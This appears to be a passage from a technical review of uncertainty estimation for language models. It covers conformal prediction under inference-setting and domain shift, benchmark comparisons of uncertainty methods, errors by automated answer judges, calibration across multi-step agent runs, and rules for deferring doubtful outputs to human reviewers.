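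Coverage was also uneven on medical questions. When Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, jointly on 16 exam subjects, coverage was above the target for professional medicine and below it for clinical knowledge. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) also uses thresholds that depend on the prompt, for systems that return several sampled answers.

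### When the model or its settings change

The labelled cases have to come from the conditions in which the system will run. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4's claims to calibrate a threshold for removing claims, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of answers with only true claims could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, which made the share drop sharply. Adding false claims to the calibration data restored the share, but only when false claims were at least about as common there as in the test data. Many more answers then came out empty.

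The guarantee can fail even for the same model and the same kind of question if an operator changes the inference settings after calibration, for example by storing the weights at lower precision to save memory or by changing the temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) examined this problem in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*.

Changing only the temperature after calibration can break the guarantee, because the calibration scores and the new scores no longer come from the same distribution and so are not exchangeable. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A system that keeps every option above 0.25 would return the second option at the higher temperature but miss it at the lower one, even if it is the right answer and the model's ranking has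 not changed.

Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, the hard multiple-choice questions mentioned earlier
- CommonsenseQA, questions about everyday knowledge
- DBpedia-14, which involves sorting texts into 14 categories
- MobileActions, which involves choosing functions on a phone

They combined three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2, giving 12 configurations. The main experiment used 4-bit precision, a temperature of 0.5, and a coverage target of 90%.

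On MMLU-Pro, coverage averaged 0.902 when calibration used matching settings. It averaged 0.639 when calibration used one of the other 11 configurations, and 0.508 with the worst configuration for each model. The table shows averages over the eight models and includes results for three remedies.

| Calibration | MMLU-Pro: coverage | MMLU-Pro: options returned | CommonsenseQA: coverage | DBpedia-14: coverage | MobileActions: coverage |
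|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching settings | 0.90 | 7.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Other settings, average | 0.64 | 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Other settings, worst | 0.51 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| All settings pooled | 0.69 | 4.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Highest threshold | 0.92 | 7.5 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Inferred settings | 0.97 | 8.6 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The mismatched systems returned four options on average when seven were needed. Without labels from the running system, an operator would see smaller sets and could mistake them for an improvement.

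The low temperature mattered more than the precision. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the temperature at 0.5 and averaged over the three precisions, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.648, almost the same as before. When they kept 4-bit precision and averaged over the four temperatures, coverage was 0.842. The worst choice of calibration settings reduced one model's coverage on DBpedia-14 to 0.22. A mismatch can also raise coverage. For Qwen2.5-7B on DBpedia-14, it rose from 0.908 to 0.946. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no rule for predicting the size or direction of the change.

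The simplest remedy is to recalibrate with the settings in use, which requires the operator to know those settings and check coverage again when they change. If the settings vary, pooling calibration cases from all of them guarantees coverage only on average over the same mix of settings. Pooling therefore failed when the models ran with only one of those settings.

Using the highest of the 12 separate thresholds protects every tested configuration. On MMLU-Pro, this raised the number of options returned per question from 7.1 to 7.5. The last method in the table infers which settings are plausible from how many options each of the 12 thresholds would return, then uses the highest threshold among the plausible settings. It divides the 10% error budget between that inference and the answer, which makes its sets larger. For two of the eight models, it reached a coverage of 1.000 on MMLU-Pro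 by returning nearly every option, about 9.5 per question.

These remedies cover only settings that the operator has tested. The experiments used small models and fixed lists of answers, so the size of the effect on larger models and free text is unknown.

### When the questions change

A hospital may calibrate a system mainly on questions about adults and then use it in a children's clinic. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this change by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. If 80% of the calibration questions and 20% of the clinic's questions are about adults, each adult case gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each child's case a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The threshold is a weighted quantile of the calibration scores. With these weights, 100 calibration cases have an effective sample size of only about 31, by a standard measure.

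Real prompts do not fall into two neat groups, and estimating how common each possible text is in each setting is not feasible. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, therefore convert prompts to embeddings and train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If p(x) is the classifier's probability that prompt x comes from the new setting, the weight is

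w(x) = [p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × (number of old prompts / number of new prompts)

Ordinary conformal prediction reserves a weight of 1 for the new case, whose score is unknown. This is why the formula contains n + 1. Under a large shift, the new case's weight can become so large that the system has to return every possible answer. Lin and colleagues limit this effect by replacing that weight with the largest weight of any calibration case. On MMLU, their method's coverage was more reliable than standard conformal prediction's, especially when the subjects differed greatly.

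The method needs a batch of prompts from the new setting, but not their correct answers. It assumes that the same prompt has the same correct answer in both settings. If a guideline changes the recommended dose, the old labels are wrong, and reweighting can't fix them. Reweighting also can't correct for a change in the model's sampling temperature or numerical precision, because the prompts stay the same and every weight would be about 1.

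Another approach lets the developer choose weights by judgement, for example to favour recent cases. Lin and colleagues point out that coverage can then fall short of the target by an amount that depends on how much the new cases differ from the old. Measuring that difference would require labelled cases from the new setting.

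## How reliable are the estimates in tests?

Most results so far come from studies of one method or a few related ones, and each study uses its own models, questions and way of marking answers. When researchers run many methods on the same questions, no family of methods always performs best, and the ranking changes with the model, the prompt and the kind of question.

### Rankings that change with the model and the prompt

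In June 2026, Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA), mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (HumanEval). They used two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen3 models, all with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model accessed through its commercial interface. All the models answered directly in one setting, and all but DeepSeek-V3 also wrote out their reasoning first in another. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA for six of the methods. All columns except the fifth are for direct answers. "Average similarity" is the graph measure that compares every sampled answer with every other.

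| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.654 | – |
| P(True) | 0.523 | 0.487 | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.695 | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.604 | 0.518 | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.741 | – |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.796 | 0.833 | 0.650 | 0.736 | 0.851 | 0.479 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.769 | 0.814 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.862 | – |
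| Average similarity | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.882 | 0.573 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, SelfCheckGPT scores 0.80 and sequence probability scores 0.62. On Qwen3-4B, sequence probability scores higher, at 0.85 to SelfCheckGPT's 0.74. Size alone doesn't explain the reversal, because SelfCheckGPT also scores higher than sequence probability on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. P(True) is the best method in the table for Qwen3-4B but no better than chance for either Llama model.

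The prompt affects an estimator's reliability as much as the model does. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the score for sequence probability fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while the score for average similarity rose from 0.76 to 0.88. Ou and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives the sampling methods more text to compare. A developer who chooses an estimator based on tests with short answers and then switches on reasoning may therefore be using the wrong estimator.

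On DeepSeek-V3, the five sampling measures that Ou and colleagues tried, along with SelfCheckGPT and BSDetector, scored between 0.48 and 0.58 on trivia. This is probably because the model's samples agreed nearly all the time, whether right or wrong, the pattern that Tan and colleagues found in self-consistent errors. Average similarity had an ECE of 0.19 and a Brier score of 0.21, and the two come this close when a score is near 1 for almost every answer, because both then approach the error rate.

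The same methods did better on DeepSeek-V3's answers to word problems, where average similarity reached an AUROC of 0.68. BSDetector, which combines agreement between samples with the model's own assessment of its answer, reached 0.81. On code, however, all but one of the seven methods fell below 0.5. Agreement between code samples is harder to measure because two correct programs can look quite different, and a correct program can differ from a broken one by a single character. The code benchmark, HumanEval, also has only 164 problems, so its AUROCs are uncertain by about five points in either direction.

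Ou and colleagues also averaged the methods' ranks over seven measures for direct answers from the four small models. Average similarity and the continuous count of meanings came first, followed by sequence probability, which ranked above every other method that needs only one answer. The average excluded DeepSeek-V3, so this ranking is a guide only for small models.

P(True) had the best AUROC (0.86) on Qwen3-4B's trivia answers, but its ECE was 0.53, so an operator would have to recalibrate its scores before treating them as probabilities.

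Some comparisons in the study may not be like for like. On Qwen3-4B's direct answers to word problems, sequence probability and stated confidence have similar AUROCs (0.61 and 0.59), but the areas under their curves of error rate against answer rate are 0.94 and 0.69. Two scores that rank answers about equally well could hardly differ that much on the same set of answers, so the self-assessment methods may have been tested on different responses. The comparison between sequence probability and the sampling methods on trivia doesn't show this problem.

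### Several right answers, or an unclear question

TriviaQA and GSM8K questions usually have one right answer, so if a model's answers to the same question vary, that is a sign it can't answer reliably. Outside such tests, answers can differ without any of them being wrong, and a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that separates these cases. The researchers started from questions with several valid answers and used GPT-5 to rewrite each in three ways. Human checkers then reviewed the rewrites. The first version has a single right answer. The second accepts any one of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out information needed to answer, so the right response is to ask for it. This gave 539 sets of three questions on matching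 subjects.

They ran 16 methods on five models through LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of standard implementations that Vashurin and colleagues had also used for a benchmark of uncertainty methods in 2025. Their measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It starts from a curve that shows how the quality of the remaining answers changes as the system rejects the most uncertain ones, up to 75% of them. With A for the area under that curve,

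PRR = (A for the method − A for random rejection) / (A for perfect rejection − A for random rejection)

so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages over the five models. For the ambiguous questions, Goloburda and colleagues mixed them with the single-answer ones, because a method needs some answerable questions to rank above them.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three |
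|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Continuous count of meanings | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density, which measures how much probability the model assigns to answers close in meaning to the one it gave, was the best method on single-answer questions but not elsewhere. No method in the study scored above 0.43 on the full mixture.

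When a question has several right answers, the uncertainty score can rise without the answers being less reliable. If a model's answers are split equally among N valid ones, the semantic entropy is ln N. With four valid answers this is 1.39, above the 0.80 of the model that gave three different doses for one drug. A threshold between the two values would reject the first model's answers, which are all right, and accept the second model's, some of which are wrong.

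Ambiguous questions can make a model seem more certain than it should. Suppose someone asks for the maximum dose of a medicine without saying that the patient is a child. If the model assumes an adult every time, ten sampled answers will agree and each will have a high probability. Goloburda and colleagues found that scores for ambiguous questions indicated less uncertainty than scores for wrong answers to clear ones. Four of the five models asked for clarification on fewer than 1% of the ambiguous questions, and the fifth on 3.5%. The prompt probably contributed, since it told the models to give only the answer. An assistant with a freer prompt might ask more often.

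The averages hide large differences between models, which the next table gives for semantic entropy and stated confidence.

| Model | Semantic entropy: one right answer | Semantic entropy: several | Semantic entropy: with ambiguous | Stated confidence: one right answer | Stated confidence: several | Stated confidence: with ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.333 |
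| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.392 | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 | 0.764 | 0.076 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 |

Semantic entropy remained reliable for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on questions with several right answers, but became much less reliable for the two most accurate models. One likely reason is that a strong model makes few mistakes, so most of the variation in its answers is between correct answers, which hides the variation caused by errors. If so, the problem will grow as models improve.

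GPT-4.1's stated confidence scored an excellent 0.855 on single-answer questions and about 0.30 in both other settings. GPT-4.1 got 511 of the 539 single-answer questions right, so the 0.855 is based on only 28 wrong answers and is less certain than it looks.

Tomov and colleagues had reached a harsher result with a different approach in *The Illusion of Certainty*, a 2026 paper that Goloburda and colleagues cite. They showed that uncertainty methods can perform almost at random when the uncertainty lies in the question. Their theoretical explanation is that the spread of a single model's answers cannot show whether the answers vary because several are valid or because the model doesn't know.

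A system could reduce the problem by first checking whether a question has one answer, and asking the user for details if the question is unclear. That check is also a model's prediction, so it needs its own test.

### Mistakes in marking the answers

Every AUROC or PRR depends on a person or program marking the answers right or wrong. Goloburda and colleagues used GPT-5, and its marks agreed with a person's on at least 98% of a sample of each question type. Such checks are uncommon. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from the main archive of the field's conferences. Six papers used human marks and 61 used a program's, but only 14 of the 61 compared the program's marks with human ones.

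Ilia and Aziz then measured how marking errors affect a comparison of uncertainty scores. Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered 100 trivia questions and 200 questions from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. A person marked the answers, and so did automated judges, which included exact matching, several measures of word overlap, and language models such as GPT-5.4-mini. Ilia and Aziz grouped the judges as good, medium or bad by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a judge's marks match a person's, with cutoffs at 0.3 and 0.7. They computed the AUROC of seven uncertainty scores under each set of marks.

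The table shows which of the seven scores did best and worst for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of questions, judged by the human marks. "Semantic confidence" is the share of sampled answers that don't contradict the given one.

| Questions and score | Human marks | Good judges | Medium judges | Bad judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, best: stated confidence | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA, worst: semantic confidence | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
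| Ambiguous questions, best: P(True) | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Ambiguous questions, worst: predictive entropy | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

On the ambiguous questions, bad judges completely reverse the ranking of the methods. Someone relying on them would choose predictive entropy, which performs close to chance, over P(True), which works fairly well.

Simple arithmetic shows why good scores suffer most. Let A be a score's true AUROC, a the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are right. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the score,

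measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5) × (a − b)

Marking errors move every AUROC towards 0.5, the chance level, and reduce high values the most. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.25, a true AUROC of 0.90 falls to 0.78, while 0.60 falls only to 0.57.

P(True) fell below 0.5, however, and random mistakes by the judge cannot push a good score that low. That can happen only if the judge is wrong more often on particular kinds of answer that the uncertainty score also treats differently. Answer length is one known cause. Ilia and Aziz cite earlier work by Santilli and colleagues, who found that both judges and uncertainty scores are sensitive to it. If a word-overlap judge marks long correct answers wrong, a score that gives long answers low confidence looks better than it is.

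Part of the decline is also a selection effect. Each combination of model and questions has only 100 answers, so the score that does best under human marks probably benefits a little from luck and would tend to look worse under any other marks. But this can hardly explain a fall of 0.37, and the general pattern remained when Ilia and Aziz resampled the questions.

A high F1 does not guarantee that a judge is safe to use, because judges with similar F1, even between 0.8 and 0.9, led to different rankings of the uncertainty methods. A judge's settings also matter. On Llama-3.1-8B's trivia answers, a word-overlap measure called ROUGE-L was a good judge with a cutoff of 0.1 but only a medium one with a cutoff of 0.3. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend marking a small sample by hand and checking whether the judge's marks lead to the same ranking of uncertainty methods as the human marks. Without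 such a check, a gap of a few hundredths of AUROC between two published methods is a poor reason to prefer one.

### Untested models, subjects and languages

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. The reversal between Llama and Qwen was seen in models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the study of judges used models with at most 8 billion. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 are larger, but both are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. Goloburda and colleagues also left out reasoning models, in which errors can build up along the chain of reasoning.

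The results on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 give some reason for caution about uncertainty estimates for newer models. Measures of agreement were weak on DeepSeek-V3's trivia answers, and variety among answers was a poor warning sign in Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 when a question had several right answers. Better models may be easier to assess in other respects, such as their stated confidence on clear questions. Results from a model with 1 billion parameters are not enough to settle whether estimates are more or less reliable for better models.

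The tests are also limited to questions in English, most of which ask for short facts. A method that does well on these can fail on other tasks. Average similarity, for example, scored 0.88 on Qwen3-4B's trivia answers with reasoning, 0.87 on word problems and 0.45 on code. Changing the language could plausibly lower scores as much, since it affects the model's knowledge, its token probabilities and the program that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. A clinic that works in Bengali or Spanish would need labelled cases in that language before relying on any of these figures.

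### Why reliable steps can make an unreliable run

An agent is a system in which a model plans, calls tools and acts over many steps. Suppose each of 50 steps is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, and the run succeeds only if every step is right. The chance of success is then

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Steps that look very reliable one at a time give a run that fails almost two times in three.

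Independence is a strong assumption. If all the errors had one shared cause, such as a misunderstanding of the task that made every step wrong in 2% of runs, 98% of runs would succeed. If instead every run failed at exactly one step, and each step failed equally often, each step would still be right 98% of the time but no run would succeed. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 98% with the same accuracy at each step.

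Lin and colleagues, in their 2026 study of agents, use this fact to show that calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run. In their example, an agent takes two steps, and the same toss of a fair coin decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two gives 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the real chance of success is 0.5. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. For any two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ,

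P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For longer runs there is a product that is always exact. It uses qₜ, the probability that step t is right given that all earlier steps were right, where the naive product uses the step's overall success rate pₜ:

P(run succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

The difference between the two rates is

qₜ − pₜ = ρₜ √(pₜ(1 − pₜ)) √((1 − R)/R)

where R is the chance that all earlier steps were right, and ρₜ the correlation between that event and step t being right. The last factor grows as R falls, so even a weak correlation matters late in a run. With pₜ = 0.98, R = 0.5 and ρₜ = 0.1, the difference is 0.014, and the error rate after a clean start is 0.6% instead of 2%. If that correlation held at every step, a 50-step run would succeed about 56% of the time, not 36%.

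Lin and colleagues looked for such correlations. When a model answered chains of separate questions, they found a correlation in only one of four conditions, where the model's reasoning on earlier questions stayed in its context, and it was barely distinguishable from zero. They found clearer evidence in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which each action changes what the agent sees next. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to be right after an error-free start, and multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the chance of getting every step right in runs beyond the first few steps.

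A running system usually has only the confidence that the agent reports, and an error in that confidence can matter more than the correlation between steps. If an agent reports 0.99 at each of 50 steps when the true success rate is 0.98, the product is 0.61 instead of 0.36. Positive correlation makes the product of true success rates underestimate the chance that every step succeeds, so if the product of reported confidences is far too high, the reported confidences need checking.

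The product also assumes that one wrong step makes the whole run fail. Many agents notice a failed search and try another, so a step can fail without harm. Defining a right step as one after which success is still possible would make the product valid again, but a monitor can't observe this during the run, and it is what the estimate is supposed to predict.

### Stated confidence during a run

A more direct approach is to ask the agent after every step how likely the whole run is to succeed, then compare its replies with the outcome. Lin and colleagues did this with four models in runs of up to 50 steps. Their measure, trajectory-checkpoint ECE, is the ordinary ECE computed over all the replies, with each reply scored against the final result of its run.

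Their most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. It answered 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for documents, with a limit of six steps, and succeeded in 65.7% of runs. The researchers compared the model's stated chance of success with several alternatives, including a formula that used only the current step number.

| Estimate | Trajectory-checkpoint ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
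|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Stated chance, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| Product of stated step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Step number and final length of the run | 0.097 | 0.204 | 0.645 |

The agent's stated chance of success separated successful runs from failed ones slightly better than the step number did, but it was worse calibrated and had a worse Brier score. Recalibration corrected the average estimate and made the Brier score practically the same as for the step number. Always guessing the overall success rate would also score about 0.23, so the agent's estimate added very little.

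The last row of the table shows how an evaluation can make a method look better than it is. Runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, and runs that reached the limit of six steps succeeded only 13% of the time. Anything that reflects the final length of the run will seem to predict failure, but that length isn't available to a monitor until the run is over. The step number is the fair comparison because it is available during the run.

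The runs in this experiment were short, with 201 of the 300 taking exactly three steps. Lin and colleagues repeated it with a leading commercial model, and used two further open models for the 50-step ALFWorld tasks. In these tests, stated confidence did not consistently outperform the step number. Lin and colleagues limit this conclusion to the set-ups they tried, which did not include estimators trained specifically for agents.

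Pooling all the steps can hide a serious fault. Suppose an agent estimates a 60% chance of success at both step 2 and step 40, but 80% of the runs with that estimate at step 2 succeed and only 40% of those with it at step 40 do. With equal numbers of each, the average success rate is 60% and the pooled ECE is zero, even though the agent underestimates its chance of success early and overestimates it late. The late error is more dangerous because by then the agent may have sent the message or changed the record.

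Lin and colleagues found this kind of drift, from underconfidence to overconfidence, when they separated the replies by step. It was clearest in the table's recalibrated estimate, which had a pooled error of 0.028 but an error of 0.260 at the worst step. Small groups can produce large errors by chance, so the researchers simulated an estimate that was calibrated at every step. In the simulation, such an extreme ratio of worst-step error to pooled error was very rare (p = 0.001). For the other estimates in the table, chance alone could explain the difference between the two errors.

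They recommend reporting the average signed difference between stated and actual success at each step. This shows the direction of the drift and needs fewer runs than calculating a separate ECE for every step. An operator of a long-running agent would want it for the last steps before any action that can't be undone.

### Uncertainty passed between components

Many systems divide the work among several components, such as a program that reads a label, a search tool and a model that writes the answer. If one component passes only its text to the next, its uncertainty is lost. Suppose a label reader has a 70% chance of having read a dose correctly, and the model that receives the text gives the right advice 99% of the time when the dose is correct and never when it is wrong. The chance that the advice is right is

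0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0 ≈ 0.69

The second model, which receives a clearly printed "200 mg", may still report 99% confidence. Sampling it ten times would not help, because all ten answers would start from the same misreading. The first model would have to pass on its confidence score or a list of possible doses, and the final estimate would have to include that uncertainty.

A model's tools and environment add uncertainty that examining the model alone cannot reveal. A database may be out of date, or a web page may have changed since the last step. A score based on the model's token probabilities or repeated answers reflects such a problem only if the text contains some sign of it.

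When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. An agent that has read another's reasoning may repeat its mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between agents that worked separately. Lin and colleagues suggest that independent checking and separate contexts reduce the dependence between steps, which would also make the product of the steps' success rates more accurate.

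Researchers have begun to build estimators for whole runs. Some carry uncertainty forward from step to step, but they need several sampled runs, specially trained weights or measurements inside each stage. Another, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, fits a simple model to features of the entire run, and its developers tested it on eight benchmarks. In 120 core papers, Lin and colleagues found no set of agent runs from different fields for comparing such estimators under the same rules.

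## What should a running system do with an estimate?

An app that reads medicine labels can respond to an uncertainty estimate in several ways:

- answer normally
- answer with a warning
- ask for more information, such as a second photograph
- retry with a new search, a different prompt or another model
- fall back to a safe default, such as a fixed message that it cannot read the label
- refer the case to a person

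A system can also combine these responses. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers staff questions about purchasing rules. If its search finds too few relevant clauses, it searches again before drafting an answer. Another component then checks the draft, and the system sends doubtful drafts to a human reviewer.

The best action depends on whether the uncertainty comes from the input, the request or the model. For example, retrying the same model does not help with errors that it repeats.

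### When to refer a case to a person

Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Accepting the output has an expected cost of eL. If the reviewer catches every error, referring the output costs c. Referral is therefore cheaper when

e > c / L

If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the system should send an output for review whenever its chance of being wrong is more than 2%.

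Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds r, the chance that an output is still wrong after review, which changes the rule to

e > c / L + r

With r at 1%, the threshold rises from 2% to 3%. This assumes that r is the same for every case. If reviewers instead miss a fixed share of the errors, the threshold is c/L divided by the share they catch, which is 4% if they catch half.

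The threshold should also vary with the kind of error, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows for classifiers. Suppose a program sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. If wrongly marking a message routine is 500 times as bad as having to review one, and wrongly marking it urgent is ten times as bad, the program should send a message for review when the chance of error is above 0.2% for a routine label or 10% for an urgent one.

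Some operators can put a price on both human review and errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which covers a content moderation system, bases the cost of review on reviewers' hours and pay, and the cost of errors on the business lost when customers leave. The harm from a wrong dose is much harder to price, so a clinic would have to set the ratio of error cost to review cost by judgement.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking. If a monitor reports a 1% chance of error for outputs that are wrong 5% of the time, the system accepts them with an expected loss equivalent to 2.5 reviews per output, when referring each one would have taken a single review. AUROC would not reveal the fault. Checking calibration at such low error rates takes many labelled cases, because a group of 100 outputs with a true error rate of 2% has a 13% chance of containing no errors.

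A ranking is more useful when reviewers can handle only a fixed number of cases, since the system can send them the most doubtful ones. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do, whether a reviewer could fix it and what the review would cost.

It seems safer to apply the threshold in ordinary software than to tell the model the penalties for errors. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), language models reviewed computer code and estimated the chance that it was acceptable. At the same threshold, every model's probabilities led to lower losses when the prompt set equal penalties for errors than when it set a high penalty. Even with the better probabilities, the system was impractical because it approved at most 2.25% of the code at that threshold.

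### Four patterns from vehicle safety

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways to design a system to respond to uncertainty. Its example is a vehicle that follows another at a safe distance. That distance depends on how hard the vehicle in front can brake, which in turn depends on how well its tyres grip the road.

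Without an estimate, the controller has to use the highest possible friction coefficient, 1.1, because a leader with good grip stops soonest. At 70 km/h, if friction alone limits braking, the leader needs 17.5 m to stop with a coefficient of 1.1 and 24.1 m with 0.8. If the coefficient were known to be 0.8, the follower could drive 6.6 m closer. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because it would let the follower get too close.

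The four patterns differ in what the model supplies and in whether the acceptable uncertainty is fixed:

- An uncertainty supervisor receives one friction estimate and the probability that it is too low. If that probability exceeds a fixed threshold, the supervisor replaces the estimate with 1.1.
- An adaptive uncertainty supervisor does the same, but its threshold depends on the situation. In the simulation, it accepted a risk of one in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and one in a million otherwise.
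- A safety margin selector receives a whole distribution and picks the lowest friction value whose probability of being too low is acceptable. It may choose 0.95 where a supervisor would have to go all the way to 1.1.
- An adaptive safety margin selector combines the distribution with a threshold that depends on the situation.

The table shows the average safe distance in the simulation for two reaction times. The design-time method uses the same uncertainty in every situation.

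| Method | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case friction | 14.67 m | 33.35 m |
| Design-time uncertainty | 13.73 m | 32.41 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.65 m | 31.33 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.31 m | 30.99 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.64 m | 29.32 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.36 m | 29.04 m |

The best pattern saves 4.3 m at either reaction time, which is 29% of the shorter distance and 13% of the longer one. Most of the gain over the simple supervisor comes from using the whole distribution, and adapting the threshold to the situation adds much less.

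These gains depend on assumed distributions of weather, friction and estimation error, not on measurements from a working system. When the friction estimates were very uncertain and the threshold was strict, the patterns did no better than the worst-case value.

A system can also use driving conditions to compute the estimate itself. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a parking system whose confidence in its obstacle detector depends on current fog, lighting and speed.

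### Text has no worst-case value

A vehicle controller can safely default to a low estimate of road friction because only overestimating friction is dangerous. Text outputs rarely have such a default. If a program cannot determine whether a prescription calls for 100 mg or 200 mg, the higher figure risks an overdose and the lower one may leave the illness untreated. The usual default is to withhold the answer, but this can also do harm if the person then guesses or misses a dose.

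The patterns still have rough counterparts in text systems. The counterpart of the supervisor can replace any doubtful answer with a fixed message. An adaptive version would apply a stricter threshold to answers about medicines than to answers about recipes, but the program must first recognise the topic and can get that wrong too.

A text system can use a set of possible answers, as in conformal prediction, in place of a distribution over friction values. But a controller can directly use a single friction value chosen with a safety margin, while a user given "100 mg or 200 mg" still has to find out which is right. A less specific answer may be safer, such as "This is paracetamol, but I can't read the strength", which keeps the part the system is sure of and identifies what the user has to check.

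Some narrow tasks have a cautious default. An app that sorts symptoms by urgency can advise a doctor's visit when its uncertainty is high, but if that happens often, it will send many people to the doctor who did not need to go.

### What a monitor does to 1,000 outputs

A monitor that blocks doubtful outputs turns some wrong answers into missing ones, which the rest of the system can detect and handle. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli, 2023) presents such a monitor for classifiers and a way to evaluate it. The evaluation has to count the correct outputs that the monitor blocks as well as the errors it catches.

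Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The monitor flags 200 outputs for review, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 790 | 10 | 800 |
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Flagging 200 outputs for review lowers the error rate among accepted outputs from 5% to 1.25% (10/800). Flagging 200 at random would have left it at about 5%. The reviewers see 160 false alarms, or four for every real error flagged. A safety claim would also need evidence that the 1.25% will hold in use.

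If an error costs as much as 50 reviews, the 50 errors would cost as much as 2,500 reviews without a monitor. Reviewing every output would cost 1,000 reviews. With the monitor, the 200 reviews and 10 missed errors together cost as much as 700 reviews. The last two totals hold only if reviewers correct every error in the outputs they review. If they miss ten of the 40 flagged errors, 20 errors reach users and the total with the monitor rises to 1,200.

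### Delay, workload and alarm fatigue

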